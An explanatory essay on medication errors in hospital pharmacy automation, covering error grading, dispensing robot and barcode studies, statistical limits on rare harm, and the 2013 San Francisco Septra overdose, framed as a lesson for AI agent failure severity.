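# Hospital Pharmacy Automation Errors and What They Show About the Severity of AI Agent Failures

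## How medicines reach hospital patients and how errors are graded

Hospital pharmacy automation is the use of machines to store, pick, label and check patients' medicines. The main machines are dispensing robots in the pharmacy, automated dispensing cabinets on the wards and barcode scanners in both places. Hospitals have used them for decades, and in that time researchers have counted medication errors and graded how much harm each one did or could have done. Their findings are also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. Like a dispensing robot, an agent can carry out many orders quickly, and the people who deploy it need to know how severe its failures are likely to be as well as how often they occur.

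### The path of a dose

A patient who needs 25 mg of long-acting metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, first needs a doctor to order it. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) reports on a 1993 study of two Boston hospitals, where doctors wrote most of the faulty orders by hand and entered only about 12% on a computer. Each order then had to be copied onto the ward's medication sheet, often by a unit secretary with no medical training working from illegible handwriting. Computerized ordering removes the copying step because it sends the order to the nurse and the pharmacy at the same time.

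A pharmacist then reviews the order for an unsuitable dose, an allergy or a clash with another drug. How well this works depends on the information on the pharmacist's screen. At one of the hospitals in Leape's study, pharmacists checked for allergies by eye and knew only about those that doctors had noted in their orders.

*Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) describes the next step, the physical work, at a 735-bed Boston teaching hospital whose pharmacy sent out about 5.9 million doses a year. Staff stock the shelves, a technician fetches the drug ("filling"), and a pharmacist checks it ("verification"). About three-quarters of US hospitals worked this way at the time. A technician who selects drugs by eye can pick a 50 mg tablet instead of a 25 mg one, or short-acting metoprolol instead of long-acting. Either is a dispensing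 error, a mismatch between the order and what the pharmacy sends out, such as the wrong drug, strength, form or quantity.

At this point, a dispensing robot picks, packs or labels the medicine from an electronic order. Other machines guide a person who does the picking. The Boston hospital bought a carousel, a large storage unit that directs the technician to the right compartment. The technician then scans the drug's barcode to confirm the pick. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (2025), a study from a 2,202-bed hospital in Taiwan, describes a counter that lights up and unlocks only the correct drawer. Scanning works only if each tablet, vial and ampoule has a barcode, so the Boston pharmacy built a repackaging center to add barcodes where manufacturers had left them off.

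The pharmacy sends each dose either to a drawer reserved for one patient or to an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled drug cupboard on the ward. Technicians fill the cabinet in advance with commonly used drugs, each in its own drawer, and nurses take doses from it for every patient on the ward. A technician who refills the metoprolol drawer is therefore responding to a restocking request and doesn't know which patient will take the tablets. A pharmacist normally reviews the patient's order before the nurse takes the drug out, but in an emergency the nurse is allowed to bypass that review by using an override.

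Finally, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug before giving the tablet, and software compares both with the order. This check is called barcode medication administration. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), even basic systems check the drug, patient, dose and time, and many also warn of an allergy or a missing order. The scanner reads only the label, so it would not have caught the error in one Pennsylvania case, where the pharmacy had put a hydrogen peroxide label on a bottle of magnesium citrate, a laxative. Nurses could also dismiss the alerts in these systems, sometimes with one keystroke. A block that the user cannot dismiss is called a hard stop.

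### Errors, near misses and harm

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a medication error. The National Academies cite a broad definition that covers any inappropriate use of a drug, harmful or not, and narrower ones that cover only mistakes that could cause harm. Researchers agree more on the terms for what follows an error. A near miss is an error that someone catches before it reaches the patient. A potential adverse drug event is an error that could injure a patient if nobody stops it before the drug is given. Leape and colleagues also applied the term to dangerous errors that reached the patient but happened to cause no harm. An adverse drug event is an actual injury from a drug. Most such injuries involve no mistake, and Leape's group found that errors caused only 70 of the 247 it identified.

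Near misses and potential adverse drug events overlap but are not the same. If a pharmacist stops a duplicate vitamin tablet, for example, the error is recorded as a near miss even though the tablet was very unlikely to hurt anyone.

The usual US scale for grading medication errors comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), which considered the need for standard categories in 1996. Its current index, a one-page chart (NCC MERP, 2022), runs from A to I in four bands. In the table below, the cases for B, C and D are real reports from the Pennsylvania advisory. The cases from E to I are illustrations, and those for E and F are based on injuries that Leape and colleagues recorded.

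| Band | Grade | Meaning | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Two drugs sit side by side in near-identical packages |
| Error, no harm | B | The error does not reach the patient | The pharmacy finds that a newborn's vancomycin syringes hold the wrong concentration and retrieves them from the ward |
| | C | The error reaches the patient and does no harm | A phenylephrine drip runs in place of insulin, with no effect on blood pressure or blood sugar |
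| | D | The patient needs monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | A nurse gives a whole bumetanide tablet instead of half, and staff watch vital signs and repeat blood tests |
| Error, harm | E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | An antibiotic runs in too fast and blood pressure falls |
| | F | Temporary harm that causes or lengthens a hospital stay | Too little of an epilepsy drug leads to seizures and extra days in hospital |
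| | G | Permanent harm | An overdose of gentamicin damages the patient's hearing for good |
| | H | The patient needs life support | An opioid overdose stops the patient's breathing and staff ventilate |
| Error, death | I | The error may have contributed to a death | A drug meant for a vein goes into the spinal canal |

The person who notices a problem is often the first to grade it. At the Saudi hospital studied in *Patterns of medication errors across therapeutic drug classes*, the staff member who files the report proposes a category, and a medication safety officer investigates and revises it if necessary.

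The index grades errors by their actual outcome. Poon and colleagues needed a different scale because their research pharmacist removed every faulty dose before it could reach a patient, so nearly all of those errors would have been graded B. They asked two physicians to judge independently what harm each error could have done and to classify the dangerous ones as significant, serious or life-threatening. The physicians compared the harm from taking the wrong drug with the harm from missing the right one and used the worse of the two. Under written rules for common cases, an error that could cause low blood pressure counted as serious, one that left high blood pressure undertreated counted as significant, and a wrong quantity or an expired drug did not count as dangerous. The physicians agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 in the first round of observation (1 is perfect agreement).

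The two scales can grade the same event very differently. A tenfold overdose that a nurse stops at the bedside gets a B on the NCC MERP index but may still rate as life-threatening on the Boston scale. An outcome grade depends on the luck and vigilance that followed the mistake as well as on how dangerous it was, while a grade for potential harm depends on a panel's opinion of harm that never happened.

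### The human baseline

The standard baseline for judging how machines affect errors is a study by Leape and colleagues. For six months, nurse investigators visited 11 hospital units at least once a day, asked staff about possible drug injuries and read every chart. Doctors then interviewed the doctors involved, and nurses interviewed the nurses, with a promise of confidentiality. The team traced 264 injuries and potential injuries to 334 errors and assigned each error to a stage of the medication process.

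| Stage | Errors | Share of all errors | Caught before reaching the patient | Led to injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 39% | 63 (48%) | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 12% | 13 (33%) | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 11% | 13 (34%) | 4 |
| Administration | 126 | 38% | 2 (2%) | 40 |

An error is more likely to be caught when more people still have to handle the order. Doctors' mistakes pass a transcriber, a pharmacist and a nurse, and staff caught nearly half of them. No one handles the order after the nurse to catch a nurse's mistake. Nurses made 86% of all the catches and pharmacists 12%. Both groups probably caught more errors than the study counted, since a nurse who queries a telephone order before writing it down leaves no record.

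The dispensing row is the relevant one for pharmacy automation, and it contains just 38 errors, including 12 doses at the wrong time and 11 wrong drugs. Look-alike packaging and sound-alike names were prominent causes of mistaken identity. Only four of the 38 errors led to injury, so a perfect pharmacy robot would have prevented few of the injuries on these wards. A bedside scan, by contrast, works at the stage where 40 injuries occurred and almost nobody caught an error.

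These percentages exclude mistakes that could not have hurt anyone, so 11% is not the pharmacy's share of all medication errors, although later publications, including the Pennsylvania advisory, quote it as if it were. The team could also count one event as an error at several stages. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy supplied it and the nurse gave it, the team counted three errors.

Jennifer Cina and colleagues published a direct-observation study of a hospital pharmacy in 2006. *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate* summarizes the results for AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped fund the study. Over seven months, observers checked 140,755 doses that technicians had filled and found errors in 5,075 (3.6%). Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these errors (79%) at verification and missed 1,059, so 0.75% of all doses would have left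 the pharmacy with an error. Ward cabinets accounted for the most errors, with an error rate of 4.2%, because they received two-thirds of all doses. Patient-specific carts had the highest error rate, 6%, and technicians filling them handled many different and less familiar drugs for each patient.

Most of the errors that pharmacists missed were harmless. Of the 1,059 missed errors, 249 (23.5%) were potential adverse drug events. A physician panel rated 70 of those as serious and two as life-threatening. In all, the panel judged 26 dispensing errors potentially life-threatening, including an adult-strength drug being sent to the neonatal intensive care unit. If the 26 include the two that pharmacists missed, pharmacists caught 24 (92%), a higher share than for errors in general. There are too few cases to tell whether pharmacists check dangerous drugs more carefully or dangerous errors are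 easier to spot.

At the Boston pharmacy's volume, an error rate of 0.75% comes to about 120 wrong doses a day. Leape's results suggest that staff outside the pharmacy would stop about a third of them. In Cina's sample of 140,755 doses, that would leave roughly 700 wrong doses reaching patients, about 165 of them capable of causing injury. This rate of around one potentially harmful dose in 850 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines two studies a decade apart and assumes that nurses catch dangerous and harmless errors equally often.

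### Why error rates do not travel

Inspectors found errors in 0.88% of the Boston pharmacy's doses before it introduced barcodes. The Taiwanese hospital's error rate before it introduced its machines was 0.0063% of orders, about 140 times lower. Greater care by pharmacists in Taiwan accounts for almost none of that gap.

The largest difference is in how the errors were found. In Boston, a trained pharmacist inspected doses that had already passed the normal checks and recorded everything wrong with them. The Taiwan figures came from a database of incidents that staff had reported. People report a small fraction of what goes wrong. *Beyond Human Error* (Yun and van Zundert, 2026) shows this with a review of intensive care studies in which observers found 0.95 errors per patient per day and voluntary reports as few as 0.02. Macquarie University describes a study at two Sydney hospitals in which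 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give drugs. One administration in ten contained a clinically important error, and staff had reported none of them. The hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Medication Error Reporting Doesn't Indicate Patient Safety*.

Definitions affect the numbers just as much. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation*, a direct-observation study of intravenous drugs on transplant wards, found at least one error in 98.8% of doses. It notes that some studies in this field count poor aseptic technique or a late dose as an error. By contrast, the Taiwanese hospital graded 97% of its early reports as category A, which NCC MERP labels "no error".

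Boston and Taiwan also used different denominators. Boston counted single doses, each pill or vial, while Taiwan counted medication orders and included outpatients. An order usually covers several doses, any of which can go wrong, so the same pharmacy would tend to show a higher error rate per order than per dose. The mismatch therefore does not explain Taiwan's low figure. The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of almost 150, as it did when Leape and colleagues reported the same dangerous errors as affecting 7.3% of admissions and five in every 10,000 doses.

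Even one pharmacy can have several error rates. Cina's observers found an error rate of 3.6% before the pharmacist's check and 0.75% after it. Poon and colleagues' figure of 0.88% comes from the same kind of inspection, but they left out controlled drugs, where errors were rarer, and weighted the remaining processes by their share of the work.

NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates* concludes that using these rates to compare hospitals, or to follow one hospital over time, is "of no value". *Why "Benchmarking" Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance* (2023), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), adds that "the easiest way to improve your error rate is to stop reporting". Both are right about voluntary reports. The objection is much weaker for a study in which the same kind of inspector applies the same definitions to the same pharmacy before and after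 a machine is installed. The change measured in such a study is informative, even though its absolute rates cannot be compared with rates measured elsewhere.

### Frequency and severity

Error counts are also a poor guide to harm. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) covered 379 admissions to three medical units and reported 530 errors in 10,070 orders. More than half of the errors involved a missing dose, and five errors injured someone. A device that only ensured doses arrived could have halved the error count on those units while barely changing the number of injuries. *Most common mistakes were wrong time, omission*, a report on 36 US hospitals and nursing facilities, gives an error rate of nearly one dose in five and classes 7% of the errors as potentially harmful.

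Severe injuries, however, result from mistakes more often than mild ones do. In the companion paper to Leape's, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reviewers judged 42% of the life-threatening and serious injuries preventable, compared with 18% of the milder ones.

The harmful share, the fraction of errors that could injure a patient, links the frequency of errors to their severity. It can rise even when the number of dangerous errors falls. Cina's pharmacists missed 1,059 errors, of which 249 were dangerous and 810 harmless. If a new machine removed 90% of the harmless errors and half of the dangerous ones, about 206 errors would remain, a fall of 81%. About 125 of these would be dangerous, so the harmful share would rise from 24% to 61%. The typical remaining error would be much worse than before, but patients would face half as many dangerous doses.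 Someone who looked only at the total would overrate this machine, while the harmful share alone would suggest that it had made the hospital more dangerous. Judging the machine requires the number of errors at each level of severity, before and after its introduction.

There are three main views on automation in hospital pharmacies. The first is that machines match drugs to orders more reliably than people do and therefore reduce both errors and harm. The second is that machines prevent small slips but leave behind, or create, rarer failures that do more damage. The third is that the workflow around a machine determines how bad a failure gets, because it sets who checks the output and how easily they can skip the check.

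## The view that automation cuts errors and harm

Supporters of automation argue that machines should fill prescriptions because a person who matches names and strengths all day will sometimes get tired or confuse two similar products. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (Takase, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022) describes the mix-ups that happen when Japanese hospital pharmacists choose from more than 2,000 medicines. They can confuse Norvasc, a blood pressure tablet, with Nolvadex, a breast cancer drug, or the 0.625 mg and 2.5 mg tablets of the heart drug bisoprolol, a fourfold difference in dose.

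A barcode reader avoids mix-ups between drugs whose names look or sound alike because each product has its own code. It also works as well at the end of a night shift as at the start. In *Robotic Pharmacy Implementation and Outcomes in Saudi Arabia*, Momattin, Arafa and colleagues (2021) cite British figures from late 2019 in which look-alike and sound-alike names accounted for 25.9% of human dispensing errors. They expect machine reading to be potentially error-free for such drugs.

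Linking a dispensing robot to the doctor's electronic prescription should prevent further errors. At Sunderland Royal Hospital in England, the prescription also produces the label and tells the robot what to pick, so nobody retypes anything. Beard and Smith (2013), in *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, use a UK survey of 7,000 dispensing errors at 66 hospitals to estimate the possible gain. The wrong drug or strength accounted for 46% of those errors, and faulty labels for another 34%. A robot that only picks drugs can address the first group, and linking it to the prescription also addresses most of the labelling errors.

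The argument applies to harm as well as errors because barcodes and robots are best suited to preventing wrong-drug and wrong-strength errors, which Takase's group singles out as a serious danger to patients. If machines remove even some of these errors and add no new dangerous ones, harm should fall.

### Results in the pharmacy

Kobe City Medical Center General Hospital, where Takase's group works, has 768 beds and installed its robots in February 2021. The main robot moves the right storage bin to a slot, where a person takes out the tablets. A camera or a scale then confirms the quantity. A smaller robot weighs and packs powders. For most drugs that do not fit in either machine, staff scan barcodes with a handheld device. A second pharmacist checked the finished prescription before and after the robots were installed.

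The researchers compared March to August 2020 with June to August 2021. By the later period, support staff with two weeks' training were operating the main robot on weekdays. The table separates errors that pharmacists caught from those that left the pharmacy undetected and were later noticed by other staff or patients.

| Type of error | Caught, before (158,548 orders) | Caught, after (114,111 orders) | Escaped, before | Escaped, after |
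|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 170 | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong strength | 83 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong drug | 39 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong dosage form | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 16 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 324 (0.204%) | 50 (0.044%) | 24 (0.015%) | 2 (0.002%) |

The errors that pharmacists caught and the errors that escaped them both fell. If caught errors had fallen only because pharmacists checked less carefully, more errors would have escaped. Most of the remaining quantity errors involved the handheld scanner, which leaves the counting to a person. Among the errors that pharmacists caught, "other" errors, such as putting a medicine into a bag with the wrong label, did not fall.

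The rate of caught errors had already dropped to 0.054% between March and May 2021, before the support staff began operating the robot independently, so they do not explain the improvement. Giving them the work did not reverse the drop, and it cut the median time a pharmacist spent on a prescription from 60 seconds to 23. The study had no control group, so some other change at the hospital may have contributed.

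The largest study, the Taiwanese *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, covered 126.6 million orders between 2017 and 2023. Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of orders to 0.0038% after the hospital introduced dispensing cabinets, to 0.0035% after it added barcode medication administration, and to 0.0014% after it added the light-guided counter. The counter brought the largest proportional drop, 60%, although people still picked the drugs there. Over the whole period, the rate of wrong-drug errors fell by 81%, while the rate of wrong-strength errors, which were rare throughout, did not change significantly.

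The hospital added its machines one after another. The error rate hardly changed during the 28 months of the barcode stage, then fell sharply once the counter arrived. That timing makes it less likely that a gradual improvement in care explains the drop. But nobody observed the dispensing directly, so a change in how willingly staff reported errors could have produced the same pattern.

The Taiwanese figures cannot show that harm fell, because the hospital graded no dispensing error as harmful at any stage, including the 11 months before automation. Four reported errors reached a patient, all after the machines began to arrive, but this is not evidence that automation increased the danger. The first stage covered only 15 million orders, compared with 111 million in the later stages, so at the later rate we would expect only about 0.5 such errors in the first stage.

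A machine can prevent errors only in the work it does, so the figures for a robot alone can look much better than those for the whole pharmacy. Hill and White, in *Impact of technology interventions on technology sensitive dispensing errors*, recorded errors found at the final check over four days in 2021 at the Royal Cornwall Hospital in England. Staff dispensed 2,461 items and made 65 errors, two-thirds in labelling, which a picking robot does not affect. The rate of errors that the technology could have influenced was 0.86% for manually picked items and 0.05% for robot-picked ones. When all errors were counted, the difference between robot and manual picking was not significant.

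The Cornish percentages also imply very few relevant errors, about one among the robot-picked items and perhaps two to five among the others. The difference is in the same direction as in the Kobe results, but one or two more errors could shrink or increase the apparent 17-fold advantage a great deal. The same study found an error rate of 4.37% when staff split packs, compared with 1.14% for original packs, so much of the remaining risk lay in work that the robot did not do.

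*Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet and robotic dispensing*, by Lin, Gamble and colleagues, found a similar gap at a large US hospital in 2021 and 2022. The pharmacy added a carousel, then a robot called the XR2. The robot handled nearly 71% of the workload with a dispensing error rate of 0%, yet the rate of caught errors across the pharmacy fell only from 0.5% to 0.41%. One likely reason is that an older robot was already filling the patients' carts before the study began, so the XR2 took over work that already had few errors. If the 0.41% covers the pharmacy's whole output, the 29% of work outside the XR2 had an error rate of about 1.4%.

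In Sunderland, Beard and Smith likewise found no errors from the linked prescribing system and robot, a finding they base on about 800,000 items a year. Errors in the pharmacy as a whole rose briefly after the installation because of mistakes at the shelves where staff still picked by hand. These shelves held part-used packs, round tubs and items too small for the robot to label. Beard and Smith say only that the overall error rate was not adversely affected. A pharmacy's overall error rate will not match its robot's unless nearly all its stock fits the machine.

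### Results on the wards

Gains on the ward matter more for patients because almost nobody catches a nurse's mistake. For *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* (2014), Cousein, Mareville and colleagues accompanied nurses on drug rounds in a 40-bed geriatric unit in Valenciennes, France. In 2010 the nurses prepared each day's drugs from a large ward stock, using orders they had copied by hand. By 2012 a pharmacy robot packed single doses into labelled bags and attached each patient's bags to a ring in order of dose time. A ward cabinet supplied drugs outside the robot's hours.

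The observers counted 74 errors in 615 doses under the old system and 41 in 783 under the new one. Adjusted for repeated observations of the same patients and nurses, the estimated error rate fell from 10.6% to 5.0%, a 53% reduction. Wrong-drug errors fell from 18 to 1 and wrong doses from 15 to 4. Omitted doses hardly changed, at 34 and 32. Some omissions happened because a doctor placed a new order after the robot had packed the day's drugs and a nurse did not fetch the missing dose from the cabinet.

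The paper's abstract reports that wrong-drug errors fell by 93.7%, from 1.9% to 0.01%, but those rates would mean a fall of more than 99%. The 0.01% is probably a misprint for 0.1%, since reducing 1.9% by 93.7% gives 0.12%. The rates calculated from the paper's counts are 2.9% and 0.13% of doses. The improvement is large on any of these figures, although the rate for the second period is based on a single error.

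Four doctors rated the seriousness of the Valenciennes errors without knowing which system had produced them. They judged that about 47% of the errors under the old system and 44% under the new one required at least monitoring the patient. That works out to a drop from about 35 such errors to 18, even though the observers watched more doses in the second period. The drop can't be attributed to the robot alone, because over the same two years the unit also moved from paper to electronic orders and pharmacists began checking every order.

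Comparing wards with and without automation at the same time avoids confusing its effect with other changes over time. *Impact of automated dispensing cabinets on dispensing errors, interruptions and pillbox preparation* (Jumeau, Francois and Bonnabry, 2021) compared eight wards that had dispensing cabinets with eight that used ordinary ward stock at a large teaching hospital. Observers who concealed their purpose watched 132 nurses fill 570 pillboxes. The nurses made errors in 1.0% of doses on the cabinet wards and 5.0% on the others.

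But the hospital had not assigned the cabinets at random, and the cabinet wards differed in other ways. Their cabinets stood in a dedicated room, and nurses there had 3.2 interruptions an hour, compared with 5.7 elsewhere. Wards in a management project meant to free up time for patients also had an error rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.4% on wards outside it. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore come from quieter rooms and better organization. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled study on blood-disease wards in Denmark that also found fewer administration errors with a combination of cabinets, electronic records and bedside scanning.

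In *Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared reported errors in one emergency department in Incheon, South Korea, before and after a cabinet was installed. Errors fell from 41 in the six months before to 14 in the six months after. The second period overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed both the work and the reporting. But errors involving drugs kept in the cabinet fell from 13 to 2, while those involving other drugs barely changed, from 11 to 10. A general decline in reporting should have reduced both. The numbers are small, and none of the errors in either period harmed a patient, so this study too could not show a reduction in harm.

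The best evidence on harm comes from a study of bedside scanning. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010) observed 14,041 doses at an academic medical center that was introducing scanners together with an electronic record of the drugs nurses gave. Excluding doses given early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Two clinicians then judged which errors could have injured someone. These potential adverse drug events fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%, a slightly larger proportional reduction than for errors overall.

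The system also eliminated transcription errors, which had affected 6.1% of orders. Mistimed doses became 27% less common, but the rate of dangerous ones did not change significantly. The study supports the first view more strongly than the much bigger Taiwanese database does, because it measured potential harm in a large enough sample to show a clear difference. The 2006 barcode study at the Boston pharmacy also found fewer potential adverse drug events after the change.

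There is much less evidence on actual injuries. In Grenoble, France, Chapuis and colleagues found that a dispensing cabinet cut errors from 20.4% to 13.5% but did not reduce those that caused harm, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*.

### The pooled evidence and the role of manufacturers

Shbaily, Dighriri and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Pharmacy Automation Systems Versus Traditional Systems in Hospital Settings*, reviewed 32 studies and pooled nine of them. They report an average effect of 0.505 in favor of automation, which they call moderately positive, and conclude that the evidence is robust. Their figures do not support that much confidence. I², which measures disagreement between studies, was 99.76%, so chance explains almost none of the variation in the results. The nine studies also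 measured different things, including errors, costs and chemical contamination.

One study, of a dispensing robot in Madrid, accounts for about 89% of the weight in the average. A study of a chemotherapy-mixing robot in Cleveland accounts for most of the rest, and the other seven studies together account for less than 1%. Shbaily's team says it used a random-effects model, which would normally give such different studies fairly similar weights. But the weights in its table are the inverse of each study's variance, as in a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all nine studies measured the same underlying effect.

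The direction of some results is also unclear. The reviewers say one robot reduced contamination but enter its result as a negative number, the same sign they use for harm. In one table they list a Saudi study as showing fewer errors with automation, but in the text they say it showed significantly more. The average of 0.505 is therefore of little use, and the individual studies are a better guide.

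In *Robotic dispensing improves patient safety, inventory management, and staff satisfaction*, Rodriguez-Gonzalez, Herranz-Alonso and Escudero-Vilaplana (2019) found that a robot reduced errors in a hospital outpatient pharmacy in Madrid. Shbaily and colleagues give the error rates as 1.31% before the robot and 0.63% after. The staff had already been using barcodes, which had presumably lowered the error rate before the robot roughly halved it.

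The Saudi hospital described by Momattin and colleagues bought the same model of robot, the Rowa Vmax, and recorded a far larger improvement, with errors falling from 1.50 per 1,000 items to an average of 0.01. The abstract gives the error rate as zero, apparently because it reports the rate ten months after the launch, while the average includes the earlier months. Two of the five authors worked for Becton Dickinson, which makes the robot, and the hospital asked the company's medical department to analyze the data in more depth.

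The result could still be right despite that connection. The hospital started with no robot and no barcode-controlled picking, dispensed only whole packs and counted only errors that staff had reported or discovered. Any of these could help explain why its result differed from Madrid's. But employees of the company that sells the robot helped judge it, and "zero dispensing errors" was a goal of the project from the beginning. A grant from Omnicell, a maker of dispensing systems, also supported the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists' group investigating the benefits of automation.

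The evidence is weakest for robots that mix injectable drugs. *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation* covers seven studies of their accuracy, five of which had no manual comparison. In one of the other two, 12.5% of manual preparations failed the accuracy test, compared with 0.9% of the robot's. But a first-generation machine at a Saudi hospital had high failure rates for dose accuracy, according to Shbaily and colleagues, and 85 of the Cleveland robot's 7,384 preparations were more than 4% off the intended dose.

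### Rare harm and the rule of three

Several of these studies report zero errors of some kind. After n doses without a particular error, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the doses are independent and that each has the same small probability p of the error. The probability of seeing no such error in n doses is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3.

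In Kobe, no wrong drug or wrong strength left the pharmacy in the 114,111 orders of the final period. The rule of three puts the upper limit for such errors at about 26 per million orders. Before the robots, five had left the pharmacy in 158,548 orders, or about 32 per million, so the final period alone barely rules out the old rate. None left in the first three months with the robots either, and including those months lowers the limit to about 14 per million. If the robots had made no difference, the chance that all five errors would fall before their introduction would be about 1%. The robots probably reduced these errors, but the data cannot show that they came close to eliminating them.

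By the same calculation, Sunderland's record of no errors in about 800,000 items is consistent with up to three errors a year. In Valenciennes, the observers had instructions to stop a nurse if a harmful error seemed likely, and they never needed to. They observed 783 doses under the new system, so the upper limit for such errors is about 0.4%, or one dose in 260. Each patient on that unit received about 24 doses a day, so if the limit applied to all their drugs, a full ward could still have three or four such errors a day.

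Deaths are much harder to study. In Poon's bedside study, roughly 7,300 of the observed doses were on units with scanners. Even if none of those doses had caused a death, the study could only have shown that fatal errors occur in fewer than about one in 2,400 doses, and any plausible rate is far lower. Showing that a machine keeps fatal errors below one per million doses would take three million doses without a fatal error. A study would need about 47 million doses before the machine was installed, and as many after, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that it halved a rate of one per million. Each of those totals is about eight years of the Boston pharmacy's output.

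Only reporting databases are that large, and the rule of three assumes that every event is recorded. In Taiwan, staff reported no harmful dispensing errors in the 56 million orders of the final stage, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about one in 19 million orders. That limit applies only to harm that someone noticed, traced to the pharmacy and reported.

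## The view that automation makes the remaining failures worse

People who hold the second view, that automation leaves rarer but more damaging failures, start from cases in which a pharmacy correctly fills a wrong order. In 2013 a dispensing robot at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) packed 38½ antibiotic tablets for a boy who needed one. A nurse gave them to him, and hours later he had a seizure. The pharmacy had made no dispensing error, because the tablets matched what the doctor had ordered.

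### The San Francisco overdose

Robert Wachter, then head of hospital medicine at UCSF, heard about the overdose at the meeting where the hospital analyzed its causes. He interviewed the staff, the boy and his mother, and made the case the center of his book *The Digital Doctor*. He also describes it in a Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

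The boy had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble, and he had come in for a colonoscopy. Most accounts give his age as 16, but *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) gives it as 12. At home he took one 160 mg tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day, and he was supposed to stay on that dose in hospital.

The mistake began on the order screen. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that the doctor's original order was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked her to change it to a dose of 160 mg. The screen kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, so when she typed 160, meaning 160 mg in total, the computer recorded 160 mg per kilogram.

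The number of tablets then followed from the boy's weight:

tablets = (160 mg per kg × weight in kg) ÷ 160 mg per tablet = weight in kg

The order was for 160 mg per kilogram and each tablet contained 160 mg, so a dose of 38½ tablets, or 6,160 mg, means that he weighed about 38.5 kg (85 pounds). Entering a total dose as a dose per kilogram multiplies the dose of any drug by the patient's weight in kilograms, which would be tenfold for a 10 kg toddler and seventyfold for a 70 kg adult. A person who takes the wrong strength from a shelf changes the dose only by the ratio between the two products, which was fourfold for the bisoprolol tablets in Kobe.

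The software warned the doctor about the dose, and she dismissed the alert. It then warned the pharmacist reviewing the order, who also dismissed the alert and approved the order. Wachter writes that the pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues and saw alerts on almost every order. The pharmacist also knew the doctor, thought well of her and guessed that the dose was part of a new protocol.

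The order went next to the robot, which had cost $7 million and had been in use since 2010. On his blog, Rough Type, the automation writer Nicholas Carr quotes Wachter's description of it. The robot took tablets from the shelves, sealed them in barcoded packets and threaded these onto plastic rings, which a van carried to the wards. The boy's 38½ tablets filled about six rings. A pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital no longer had pharmacists check the robot's work, "because the idea is you're paying so much money because it's so accurate".

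The nurse who received the packets had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed odd to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH. She also asked the boy. He didn't know, but his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. The nurse reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order and that scanning the barcode would settle the question. When she scanned the first tablet, the system prompted her to scan 38 more. At that stage, as Wachter puts it, the barcode's job is to "defend the order". The scan could confirm that she had the ordered drug and quantity, but not that the quantity made sense.

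The boy took all the tablets. He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Then he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care. On the NCC MERP index, that is at least category F, for harm that lengthens a hospital stay, and category H if staff had to keep him breathing. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter says that the boy could easily have died and credits his survival to "dumb luck", since this antibiotic is not among the most dangerous drugs. The same error with an opioid might well have killed him.

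### Exact execution and missing checks

According to Wachter, the pharmacy technician whom the robot replaced would have started pouring the same order from a big jar of Septra and stopped about halfway through to ask the pharmacist what was going on. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the pseudonymous surgeon Skeptical Scalpel (2015) likewise thinks that a pharmacist counting out the tablets twenty years earlier would probably have questioned the order.

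On this view, people become more likely to stop as an order becomes stranger, partly because a huge dose takes more work to prepare. A robot without a dose limit fills an order for 38½ tablets just as it fills an order for one, so its reliability, an advantage with correct orders, becomes a danger when the order is absurd.

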